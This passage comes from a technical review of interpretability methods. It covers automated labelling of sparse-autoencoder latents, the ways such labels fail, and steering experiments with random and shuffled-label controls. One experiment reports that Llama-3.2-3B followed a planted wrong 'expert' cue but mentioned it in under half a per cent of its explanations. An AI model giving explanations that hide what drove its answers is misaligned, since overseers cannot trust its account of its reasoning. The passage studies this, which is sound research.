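Changing the prompt has a similar effect. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a stable core of latents across prompts, and *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) separates core nodes from others whose activity varies when the wording changes slightly. But the core may not be visible in single latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all twelve. Larger transcoders split the word's uses more finely, so a "say during" supernode can contain different latents on different prompts and in different transcoders.

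Anthropic has released tools that let anyone rebuild a graph for some open models, but interpreting the graph still takes human work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce the labour of naming groups, while *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. Several researchers could test this step directly by interpreting the same graph and comparing their groups and labels, which comparing edges between two graphs does not do. One researcher might name the three latents in the acronym example "digital" and another "words beginning with D". Suppressing the group should make the "D" in "DAG" less likely under either name, so that experiment can't show which is correct.

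## Naming features from the text that activates them

Most labels in an attribution graph come from reading the text that activates each latent. A researcher runs a model over a large body of text, collects the passages on which a latent is most active, and looks for what they have in common. If the passages all mention tight ends, a position in American football, the latent gets the label "tight end". Large dictionaries have millions of latents, so researchers now usually have one language model write the labels and another score them.

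A label based on activating text is a guess about when a latent is active. It can be too narrow and miss some of the text that activates the latent, or too broad and cover text that does not. The usual scoring methods detect labels that are too narrow much more reliably than labels that are too broad.

### Writing and scoring a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the automated procedure. They had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the steps:

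1. Run the model on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 on which a neuron is most active.
2. Show these texts and the neuron's activations to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short label.
3. Give only the label to another language model, the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some test texts.
4. Compare the predictions $s$ with the true activations $a$.

The simulation score is the correlation between the two:

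$$\text{simulation score} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(s, a)}{\sigma_s\, \sigma_a}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they have no linear correlation with them. Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random texts are a weak test of a label. Researchers therefore usually score labels on a mix of top-activating and random texts.

OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that are easier to label, by adjusting a direction to fit its label and then relabelling it. In one layer, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons. The gain fits the view that single neurons are the wrong units, though we would expect some increase from optimising for the score.

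Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to predict a value for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) instead treat a label as a classifier that should separate text that activates a latent from text that does not. In detection, a language model reads the label and several short passages, then picks out those that activate the latent. In fuzzing, every passage activates the latent, but some have the wrong tokens highlighted, and the model has to identify the passages with the correct highlighting. For the "tight end" latent, highlighting only the word "about" would be incorrect.

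EleutherAI, the research group that developed detection and fuzzing, estimated in July 2024 that scoring a million latents with a small commercial model would cost about $125 by either method and $4,700 by simulation. The scores are not interchangeable, because over 600 latents Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation with simulation of 0.70 for fuzzing but only 0.44 for detection.

The choice of passages also affects the label. When the explainer was given only the top passages, it tended to write labels that fitted those passages well but failed on weaker activations. Sampling passages from the full range of activations gave better scores on average, but sometimes produced labels too vague to be useful. Some latents supply few or no passages. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for a layer of Gemma 2 9B, 15 per cent never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

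### A latent for some uses of "stop"

During the work on GPT-2 XL, Leo Gao noticed a neuron that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that a label covering every "stop" still scores highly. EleutherAI uses a similar example, a latent that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

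Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 uses of "stop", and a latent is active on 50 of them, 30 after "don't" and 20 after "won't". A label's recall is the share of the latent's activations that it covers, and its precision is the share of the cases it covers that activate the latent. The label "the word 'stop'" covers all 50 activations, so its recall is 100 per cent. But it also covers the other 950 uses, so its precision is 5 per cent.

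We can test the label by detection, with 50 activating passages and 20 random ones, the numbers EleutherAI used. If "stop" makes up one token in 10,000, there is only a 6 per cent chance that any of the 20 random passages, each 32 tokens long, contains it, so the scorer will almost certainly classify everything correctly. But if we replace the random passages with others that contain "stop", the scorer will get every one of those wrong. The table compares three labels by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating passages. Guessing gives 50 per cent.

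| Label | Precision | Recall | Score with random negatives | Score with negatives containing "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 5% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 100% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With random negatives, the broad label scores the same as the correct one and higher than the narrow one, although the narrow one is much closer to the truth. A language model can therefore get just as high a score without mentioning "don't".

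Fuzzing does not solve the problem, because all its passages activate the latent, and in those passages "stop" nearly always follows "don't" or "won't". Simulation could solve it in principle. For a rare latent that is either on or off, the correlation is approximately

$$\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}} = \sqrt{0.05 \times 1} \approx 0.22$$

if we test the broad label on the whole corpus. But the usual mixture contains top-activating texts, where the broad label is right, and random texts, where "stop" hardly occurs. On these the correlation is close to 1.

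Gao and colleagues expect the problem to worsen as dictionaries grow, because latents become rarer and more specific. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found that even labels with good scores can make both kinds of error. Among the labels that GPT-4 scored in the top 0.6 per cent, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50.

Two labels for the same latent can predict different activity. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts labels for latents, lists two for one latent in GPT-2 small. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as responding to the word "stop" in various contexts, and GPT-4o mini described it as responding to phrases about stopping or cessation. The first label predicts that the latent will be active on "bus stop", and the second predicts that it will be active on "the shelling ceased". Testing the latent on either phrase could help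 decide between the labels, but random text will rarely contain such a phrase.

### Tests that catch broad labels

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the latent. For the "stop" latent, "Please stop the car" would be one. They report that close negatives refute labels more effectively and expose biases in existing labelling methods. Their method revises a label repeatedly and allows it to have several parts, because one short phrase often cannot describe everything a latent responds to.

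EleutherAI also tried taking counterexamples from text that activates a latent with a similar direction. But each close counterexample tests only the ways it differs from the activating text. If none of the counterexamples includes "never stop", the test cannot show whether the latent responds to "don't" and "won't" or to negation in general.

Gao and colleagues measured precision using token patterns instead of English labels. They took texts that activate a latent, cut each to the shortest ending that still activates the latent, and replaced tokens with a wildcard wherever this made no difference. A program can search new text for the resulting patterns, such as "don't stop" and "won't stop", with little compute. For one latent the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and for another 0.06 and 0.05. But the method captures only very simple patterns, so a low score may mean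 that the latent responds to something that such patterns can't describe.

One can also have a language model write new text from the label and check whether the latent activates. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent in Gemma 2 9B that Neuronpedia labels as coding syntax related to web development or programming instructions. A sentence about HTML buttons, written from that label, did not activate the latent. A sentence written from a more specific label, which mentioned the programming language Dart and its core library, activated it strongly.

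In six layers across three models, Neuronpedia's default labels scored between 16 and 38 per cent on this kind of test. Labels from the stronger models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored between 19 and 56 per cent, and did better than the default labels in nearly every layer. An explainer that He et al. trained with activation as the reward scored between 27 and 58 per cent. Writing new text from a label tests precision well but recall poorly. If a feature also fires on "won't stop", the label "'stop' after 'don't'" would still pass every time, because nobody writing from that label would think to include "won't stop".

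Some latents are hard to name from the text that activates them, however the names are tested. EleutherAI describes one in the small model Pythia-70M that activates on apparently unrelated function words and punctuation marks. Llama 3 70B could not identify a pattern until its input included the tokens that the latent promotes, among them "her", "she" and "herself". It makes more sense to describe the latent as preparing a pronoun than as detecting something in the input.

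Using language models both to write and to score labels adds a further risk. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a latent has no correct answer to check either model against. Their system compares labels from three explainers under three scores and directs people to the latents most worth inspecting. Agreement between explainers is some evidence for a label, but Kim and colleagues concede that it may reflect a shared bias. For example, three models shown only "don't stop" and "won't stop" might well all write "the word 'stop'".

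### One neuron, three patterns

A label may also depend on where the text came from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT, an early language model, on 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions posted on Quora, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer produces for a special token at the start. They treated each number as a neuron and read the ten sentences that activated it most.

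On Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one Wikipedia collection, they began with dates and reported events, such as a pilot ramming a bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Each source alone would have suggested a clear label that the other two contradicted. The neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

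Random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, looked as meaningful as individual neurons. Two annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set had been chosen for strong activation or at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions, and 14 per cent of those chosen at random. A pattern among the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly is therefore no evidence that the neuron matters more to BERT than a random direction.

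Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to how sentences are arranged in activation space. Sentences with similar content lie close together, and text from each source occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to that topic. In text from another source, different sentences lie furthest along the same direction.

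They also checked whether a word becomes steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rises. It did for 27.0 per cent of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 22.7 per cent in one Wikipedia collection, but for only 7.4 per cent in both. We would expect about 6.1 per cent ($0.270 \times 0.227$) if the results in the two sources were unrelated, so few of these relationships seem to hold across sources.

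Sparse latents are less exposed to this problem. A BERT neuron has a value on every sentence, so it always has a top ten. But if a latent is inactive throughout a set of novels, the researcher can tell that the novels don't contain what it responds to. Paulo and colleagues also found no significant difference in scores when they collected passages from a dataset the autoencoder wasn't trained on. Both datasets were broad, however, so a label based on a narrow source still needs testing on other text.

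### Many latents with the same label

Even an accurate label may fail to identify a latent, because other latents may fit it equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand, and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 latents, and 82 per cent of the latents shared their label with at least one other.

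McCann measures the resulting ambiguity in bits. Picking out one of $N$ latents takes $\log_2 N$ bits of information, or 9.50 for 722 latents. If label $a$ names $n_a$ latents, the information still missing after someone reads the label is, on average,

$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

This comes to 2.85 bits, equivalent to a choice between about seven latents. "Plural nouns" accounts for 0.93 bits of it.

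These figures depend heavily on how the latents were chosen. The labels come from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), who studied how models make verbs agree with their subjects in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should give "does" a higher probability than "do". They looked for latents with a large effect on the choice between singular and plural verbs, and unsurprisingly, many respond to singular or plural words. Of the 15 most common labels, 13 concern grammatical number, and together they cover 307 latents.

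| | All latents | Without the 13 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 722 | 415 |
| Different labels | 235 | 222 |
| Latents per label | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Latents that share a label | 82% | 69% |
| Missing information | 2.85 bits | 1.24 bits |
| Equivalent number of latents | 7.2 | 2.4 |

The ambiguity falls by more than half, but most of the remaining latents still share a label. Less common labels about number may also remain among the 222, so the true effect of the choice of topic could be larger. (McCann's counts have a small unexplained gap as well: 470 latents from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, less one duplicate, make 746.)

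The figures also depend on how the labels were written and counted. According to the code repository of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the labels serve mainly to annotate circuit diagrams, where a short label that groups similar latents is useful. The researchers sometimes recorded finer distinctions in separate notes, such as that one "plural nouns" latent activates in algebra and another in several languages. McCann counts only the labels, so the figures leave out these distinctions. But McCann also treats "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels, which makes sharing look less common than it is.

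Some latents may share a label because of the model's structure. The 101 "plural nouns" latents come from 18 different places in the two models, and successive layers pass much of the same information along the residual stream, so latents in neighbouring layers could respond to the same thing and both be labelled correctly. But it would still be misleading to write that "the model uses its plural-noun latent", because the model has more than one, and ablating one would leave the others in place.

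An ordinary detection score is computed for one latent at a time, so it cannot show whether a label distinguishes that latent from similar ones. McCann proposes testing each latent $f$ against each similar latent $g$. A language model is given $f$'s label and two texts, one that activates only $f$ and one that activates only $g$, and chooses which text better fits the label. If the label identifies $f$, the model should choose the text that activates $f$. A label that fits both latents equally well would lead to the right choice only half the time.

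McCann has not yet run this test, which would take about 32 times as many judgements as ordinary detection. An alternative that would need fewer judgements is to divide each latent's detection score by the number of latents that share its label, which would reduce a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to 0.009. This seems too harsh, since a latent's score would fall whenever someone correctly applied the same label to another latent.

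### Splitting, absorption and unstable dictionaries

The set of latents to be labeled depends on how researchers train the dictionary. One latent in a small dictionary often splits into several in a larger one. The "stop" latent, for example, might split into one for "don't stop" and another for "won't stop". The original label, though correct in the smaller dictionary, would be too broad for either.

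Some splits follow no meaningful boundary. Kim and colleagues describe two latents that divide mathematical terms between them for no apparent reason. Each looks like a clean "mathematics" latent on its own, so scoring them separately would not reveal the problem.

In absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, a latent appears to track a concept but stays inactive on some arbitrary examples of it, where a more specific latent is active instead. The penalty that makes autoencoders sparse can cause this. Suppose that words beginning with S share a direction $u$ and that the word "short" adds its own direction $v$, so its activation is $u + v$. The two directions are perpendicular, and each has length 1.

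A dictionary could have one latent for $u$ and one for $v$, both active on "short" with strength 1. The sparsity penalty is then $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$. A second dictionary could instead have a "short" latent with direction $u + v$, and an "S" latent that stays off on this word. The reconstruction is just as accurate, but $u + v$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the second dictionary. The "S" latent can implement this exception by reading the direction $u - v$, which gives 0 on "short" and 1 on other words beginning with S.

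If "short" makes up 2 per cent of the words beginning with S, the label "begins with S" has a precision of 98 per cent, so even a careful score would barely reflect the latent's failure to fire on "short". But ablating the latent to remove first-letter information would leave that information intact for "short".

Dictionaries can also differ when researchers train them in nearly the same way. In two 2025 papers that McCann cites, Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting values learn different latents, and Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and concluded that the method doesn't find a canonical set of units.

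A label therefore applies first to a latent in one dictionary. A researcher needs further evidence, such as similar latents in other dictionaries, to conclude that the model itself represents the concept. But the absence of a matching latent does not show that the model lacks the information. In the absorption example, both dictionaries reconstruct exactly the same activations but divide them differently.

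An average interpretability score that counts every latent in a dictionary equally gives very little weight to the few that supply a disproportionate share of the activation, so it can make them look more interpretable than they are. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of autoencoders with between 4,000 and 128,000 latents. In the median autoencoder, the ten latents that were active most often supplied 7.8 per cent of the total activation on an input. The latents that contributed most were systematically less interpretable than the rest and more likely to have near-duplicates.

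### What defenders of sparse autoencoders reply

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, argue that a latent can be interpretable even if nobody can put its meaning into a short phrase. They require only that people can tell text that activates it from text that does not. In their test, a person sees five passages and has to pick the one that does not activate the latent. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 latents and succeeded 64 per cent of the time, or 78 per cent when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations.

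These results are good evidence that most of the latents respond to something recognisable. They don't show what it is, because the odd passage out is usually easy to spot. With the "stop" latent, four passages would contain "stop" and the fifth almost certainly would not, so a person could pick out the fifth without noticing "don't" or "won't" in the others.

Defenders can also point out that latents do better than neurons. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for latents score much higher than labels for neurons, and Marks and colleagues' paid raters also judged latents more interpretable. High scores alone are weaker evidence than they seem, since later studies that McCann cites obtained similar scores from dictionaries trained on networks with random weights. Gao and colleagues accept that many latents in their GPT-4 dictionaries do not yet have a single meaning, but think that better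 methods and larger dictionaries could overcome this.

The most persuasive reply is that researchers have used their readings of latents to fix a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. On a balanced set that included female professors and male nurses, it was right only 61.9 per cent of the time, because it relied largely on gender. They found 67 latents that influenced the classifier, read the text that activated each one and the tokens it affected, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Removing those 55 raised the accuracy to 88.5 per cent. The classifier's output then matched gender 54.0 per cent of the time, close to chance, down from 87.4 per cent.

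For comparison, they removed the 55 latents that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set, which the readers did not have. Accuracy was again 88.5 per cent, so human judgement did as well as selection using the extra data. Selection by human judgement failed with neurons because hardly any of them were interpretable.

The task required judging only whether each latent was relevant to profession. Someone who mislabelled a "she" latent as "female names" would still have correctly removed it. Labels that are too broad, or that several latents share, can therefore be good enough for sorting latents into two groups. Claiming that a particular latent stands for deception requires a much more precise label, and the professor and nurse experiment does not show that reading activating text can supply one.

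## Testing names by changing the feature

A label written from activating text predicts when a latent is active. Researchers often want to know something else: what the model will do if they turn the latent up or remove it. In steering, they add the latent's direction to the activation $h$ with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d$$

Here $d$ is the latent's dictionary direction, scaled to length 1. If the output changes in the way expected from the label, researchers count the result as support for the label.

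A label can correctly describe the text that activates a latent and still fail this test. Whether a latent is active depends on the vector with which it reads the activation, whereas steering uses only the direction it writes, $d$. If $u_t$ is the model's output vector for token $t$, steering with strength $\alpha$ directly changes that token's logit by roughly $\alpha\,(u_t \cdot d)$. Suppose $u_t \cdot d$ is 0.2 for the word "war" and $\alpha$ is 20. The logit of "war" then rises by 4, so its probability relative to a word whose logit stays the same grows about 55-fold. This calculation doesn't use the text that activates the latent. Training links the two vectors, because $d$ has to help reconstruct the activations on that text, but later layers may use $d$ for something else or not at all.

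### Input labels and output labels

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Turning it up makes the model write about war. A label based on inputs would mention business, and one based on outputs would mention war. The two together explain the latent best, because it promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

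The study tested two ways of labeling a latent by its effect on the model's output. One multiplies the latent's direction by the model's output vectors and gives a language model the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other increases the latent's activation on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose logits change most. The study compared these labels with ordinary ones written from activating text, using one test for the inputs that activate the latent and another for its effect on the output.

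For the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the latent according to its label and five that should not. The label passes if the latent's average activation is higher on the first set. For the output test, the researchers use the latent to steer the model at four strengths on three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and do the same with two other latents chosen at random. A language model then reads the label and picks the matching set from the three sets of generated texts. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

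Input labels usually did better than output labels on the input test and worse on the output test. For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, input labels passed the output test 49.2 per cent of the time, and labels from the output vectors passed 56.5 per cent of the time. If the judging model guessed whenever it did not recognise the right texts, it recognised them in about 24 and 35 per cent of cases. Neither kind of label is a reliable guide to steering, although combining them improved performance on both tests. The output test is also lenient because the alternatives come from unrelated latents, so "war" and "military history" would probably both pass.

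Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two labels for each of 100 latents whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar in 41 cases. In 23 they described complementary aspects, in 23 the output label was more general, and in 13 they had no clear relation. So a latent's two labels may have little in common even when they pass both tests.

These differences matter when someone searches a list of labels for a latent to steer with. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each latent two scores based on the tokens it promotes. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text that activates the latent, and the output score measures how well they match the latent's effect on what the model writes. Latents with high output scores steered Gemma 2 models much more effectively, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant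 to the concept.

### Interventions on labelled neurons

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the labels that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL's neurons, using both prediction and a form of intervention called activation patching. If a neuron labelled "years" carries the year, copying its activation from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

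The researchers applied this test to numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, with tasks such as converting units, changing a verb's tense and naming a capital. They patched the neurons whose labels best matched the concept, in groups ranging from 1 per cent of a layer to the whole layer. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons labelled as responding to numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words in the task.

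The better-performing neurons in that last comparison were also chosen from their activity alone, and in the first layer the top 20 per cent of them accounted for 80 per cent of the layer's effect. Activity can therefore help to locate the neurons that matter, and the labels failed at least partly because they described that activity poorly. The researchers also found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. When a behaviour depends on hundreds of neurons, finding no effect from patching one is weak evidence against its label.

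### Off-target effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure steering with benchmarks instead of a few striking examples. Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 of its latents, whose labels related to social bias and political ideology, at strengths from −20 to 20. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely fell at strengths between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range. The useful range was the same for all 29 latents, which surprised the researchers.

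Within this range, many effects agreed with the labels. Raising the strength of a latent labelled "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 points. But it also increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a latent with a label about immigration changed that share by only 3.9 points. A latent labelled "Gender bias awareness" raised measured gender bias by 10 per cent and measured age bias by 13 per cent.

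Anthropic calls such results off-target effects. That term is accurate only if the label correctly identifies the target. If the "pro-life" latent represented social conservatism, its effect on immigration answers would be on target and the label would be too narrow. Alternatively, the latent could represent only opposition to abortion, and later layers could link that to views on immigration because the two often occur together in text. Steering the latent while asking the model about other issues that divide conservatives from liberals would show how far its influence extends, but not whether the link lies in the latent or in later layers.

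The "awareness" label has a different problem, because it doesn't imply which way the latent should move a bias score. A model more aware of gender bias might avoid it, or might bring gender into every answer and score as more biased. Either result would have seemed to fit the label, so the experiment could hardly have refuted it. Anthropic concluded that there is no inherent reason for a latent's effect on the output to correspond to the contexts that activate it.

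### Layer, strength and context

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* repeated the basic steering experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, with a dictionary of about 32,000 latents for each of its 32 layers. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic text, and in late layers it often did little. The strength needed also varied. Steering a coffee latent with a coefficient of 2 changed the completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee, while a latent for regret and sadness was steered with 10. For a latent for lists, the researchers used 5 on "Let us talk about" and 15 on a sentence about photosynthesis. These examples are hand-picked and cover few latents, but they show why a failed attempt at one layer and strength is weak evidence against a label.

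The paper also points out that a stable MMLU score doesn't show that steering works, since steering a latent that has no effect on the model would also leave the score unchanged. This is a fair criticism of using the useful range to measure success, although Anthropic's bias and opinion tests did find effects within that range.

Steering can also correct a label. A latent in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee", but it was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". The model normally continued a sentence about a funeral that ended in "lowered the" with "coffin". When the researchers suppressed the latent, the model wrote about a casket instead. The label "words beginning with 'coff'" predicts this change, unlike "references to coffee".

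A test at only one strength can miss such evidence. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in Gemma 2 2B whose activating text suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning statements such as "I have no feelings". When asked open-ended questions about its interests, the unsteered model made such disclaimers in 97.2 per cent of its answers. At a strength of −200, this fell to 61.1 per cent, which fits the label. But the share of answers using a collective "we" rose from 5.6 to 100 per cent, and the text remained as fluent as before. Counting only disclaimers would have confirmed the label and missed this larger change.

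In Qwen3-1.7B, steering a latent with a similar label reduced disclaimers in both directions. The disclaimer rate was 87.5 per cent without steering, 3.1 per cent at −1000 and 34.4 per cent at +500, where the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. The evidence here is weaker because only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition. A search through the other top-ranked Qwen latents found no further clear case, partly because steering often damaged the text before any new style could appear.

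### Random directions

Any large enough change to an activation will disturb the output. If steering with an "email address" latent stops a model from revealing addresses, the latent may represent email addresses, or the steering may have made the model worse at writing in general. Researchers can test this by steering equally hard in a random direction.

In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that earlier work on suppressing personal data lacked this control. Their main example is PrivacyScalpel, a 2025 method that reportedly cut email address leakage from 5.15 per cent to zero. Its evaluation did not determine whether leakage fell because the method suppressed private information or because it disrupted the model more generally, making email addresses harder to write.

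They trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on invented medical notes containing names, patient numbers, telephone numbers and email addresses. They tested each of these four types of data at three layers per model, which gave 36 cases. In each case, they chose the latent that most reduced the probability of the true data, then reversed its contribution to the activation. The random control changed the same positions by the same amount.

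Seventeen of the 36 interventions succeeded when judged by log-probability alone. Success meant a fall of at least 0.3, which cuts the probability of a typical token by roughly a quarter. Lee and colleagues also required the true data to fall in the ranking of possible tokens, and the latent's effect on both measures to be at least five times that of a random direction, and only one case passed. Lowering the required ratio to two would have admitted only two more, so the result does not depend on an unusually strict threshold.

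A direction drawn from all of activation space is an easy opponent, because it will usually point somewhere that the model rarely uses. They therefore ran a harder comparison with the directions of 20 other latents from the same dictionary. The results for names show the difference:

| Model and layer | Effect of chosen latent compared with random directions | Other latents with a stronger effect |
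|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | about 1,995 times as large | 0 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 8 | larger | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | 0.37 times as large | 20 of 20 |

The layer 8 latent would have kept its label if the researchers had used only unrestricted random directions. They had also selected this latent for all four kinds of data, so a label like "patient names" would have been doubtful from the start. The layer 16 latent had a specific effect. Suppressing it changed accuracy on three knowledge tests by at most one point, whereas two of the unsuccessful interventions lowered accuracy by between 12 and 34 points.

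Random directions also damage a model's output, so they are not a neutral control. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used pushes that made Qwen's activations about 1.5 times as long, with a cosine of 0.64 to the original. Adding a perpendicular vector 1.2 times as long as the activation would have a similar effect. At that size, random directions reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, so the useful comparison was between kinds of damage. When the researchers suppressed three latents related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder together, 7 of 72 answers contained meaningless placeholder codes, such as "Vc. 100+" in a recipe for tomato soup. Random directions produced such codes in 6 of 2,400 answers.

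They also suppressed five other sets of three latents, matched for the size of the push. This damaged the text too, but none of the 360 resulting answers contained the codes. The effect is therefore specific to the original three latents, though nobody would expect it from their labels.

### Directions fitted to shuffled labels

Researchers also steer along directions found without an autoencoder, such as those for refusal and evaluation awareness. They fit such a direction to examples labelled with the concept, and the fitting itself can produce a direction with a large effect. Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested for this in *What Would Falsify It?* by fitting a second direction to the same activations with scrambled labels.

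The experiment tests whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on the information that caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question begins with a sentence saying that a domain expert chose a certain option, which is always wrong. In Llama-3.2-3B, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 63.8 percentage points, but only 0.43 per cent of the model's explanations mentioned the cue. The model might still use the cue internally when it explains its answer. To check, Eftekharizadeh fixed the answer at the cued option $X$, asked the model why it had chosen $X$, and compared the run with one in which the cue named another wrong option, $X'$.

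For question $i$, let $d_i$ be the difference between the activations under the two cues, at the last token before the answer. The model of the data gives each option $c$ its own vector $\beta_c$:

$$d_i = \beta_{X'} - \beta_X + \varepsilon_i$$

Least squares estimates these vectors from four-fifths of the questions. For each remaining question, the direction to test is $v = \hat\beta_{X'} - \hat\beta_X$, scaled to length 1. The fit was excellent, explaining 95 per cent of the variation in the differences for questions it had not seen. The necessity test then erases the activation's component along this direction,

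$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

and measures how far the probabilities for the first word of the explanation move towards what they would be under the other cue. A score of 100 per cent would mean that erasing the direction had as much effect as really changing the cue.

Two controls went through the same procedure. The first was a random direction drawn to match the typical spread of the activations. For the second, Eftekharizadeh randomly relabelled the options separately for each training question and refitted the vectors to the same differences. The table gives the scores for three random draws of each control.

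| Direction erased | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the cue | 0.28% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| Fitted to shuffled labels | 0.18% | 0.22% | 0.17% |
| Random, matched spread | −0.10% | −0.03% | −0.07% |

The cue direction had a clearly larger effect than the random directions in every draw. By the usual standard, this would count as evidence that the model uses the cue's identity when it explains its answer. But the shuffled directions reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. The claim failed because the rule fixed in advance required the upper end of the confidence interval for this share to be below 50 per cent.

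The shuffled control is stricter than a random direction because it keeps more of what could produce an effect by accident. A random direction reflects how activations vary in general, including differences between questions that are unrelated to the cue. The shuffled direction combines the differences that appear when the cue changes, so it points towards parts of the activation that respond to the cue. It is fitted to the same questions by the same procedure as the real direction, but its labels carry no information about which option the cue named. Edit size doesn't explain the result either, since the typical shuffled edit was between 0.83 and 1.04 times as large as the real one.

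Eftekharizadeh notes that this comparison does not isolate the effect of the cue's identity. Relabelling each question separately also changes which options are paired, and the shuffled data contain three to four times as many distinct pairs as the real data. Changing the cue from $X$ to $X'$ also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer under discussion or contradicts it, so an effect could come from the agreement instead of the option.

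The option vectors explain nearly all the variation in the differences, so a direction built from those differences with shuffled labels probably still lies mostly in the part of the activation that distinguishes one cue from another. Erasing it could remove real information about the cue. A strong result for the shuffled direction therefore counts against the claim that the real direction in particular carries the contrast between $X$ and $X'$, but it is weaker evidence that the explanation doesn't use the cue, so Eftekharizadeh concludes only that such use is not established. The real direction still had a reliably larger effect than the shuffled one in two of the three draws, but the whole effect was tiny.

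A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, satisfied the rule on a different test, which replaces the activation's component along the direction with its value under the other cue. Shuffled directions reproduced only 16 to 23 per cent of that effect. However, the real edits were about three times as large as the shuffled ones. All the directions had length 1, but the size of an edit depends on how much the activation differs between the cues along that direction. The larger effect may therefore be due to the larger edits.

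## Controls where the right answer is known

Researchers can test a single direction with shuffled labels, and a whole method by applying it to a network whose contents they already know. In a null control, the network cannot contain what they are looking for, so a sound method should find nothing. They can also build a mechanism into a network and check that the method finds it.

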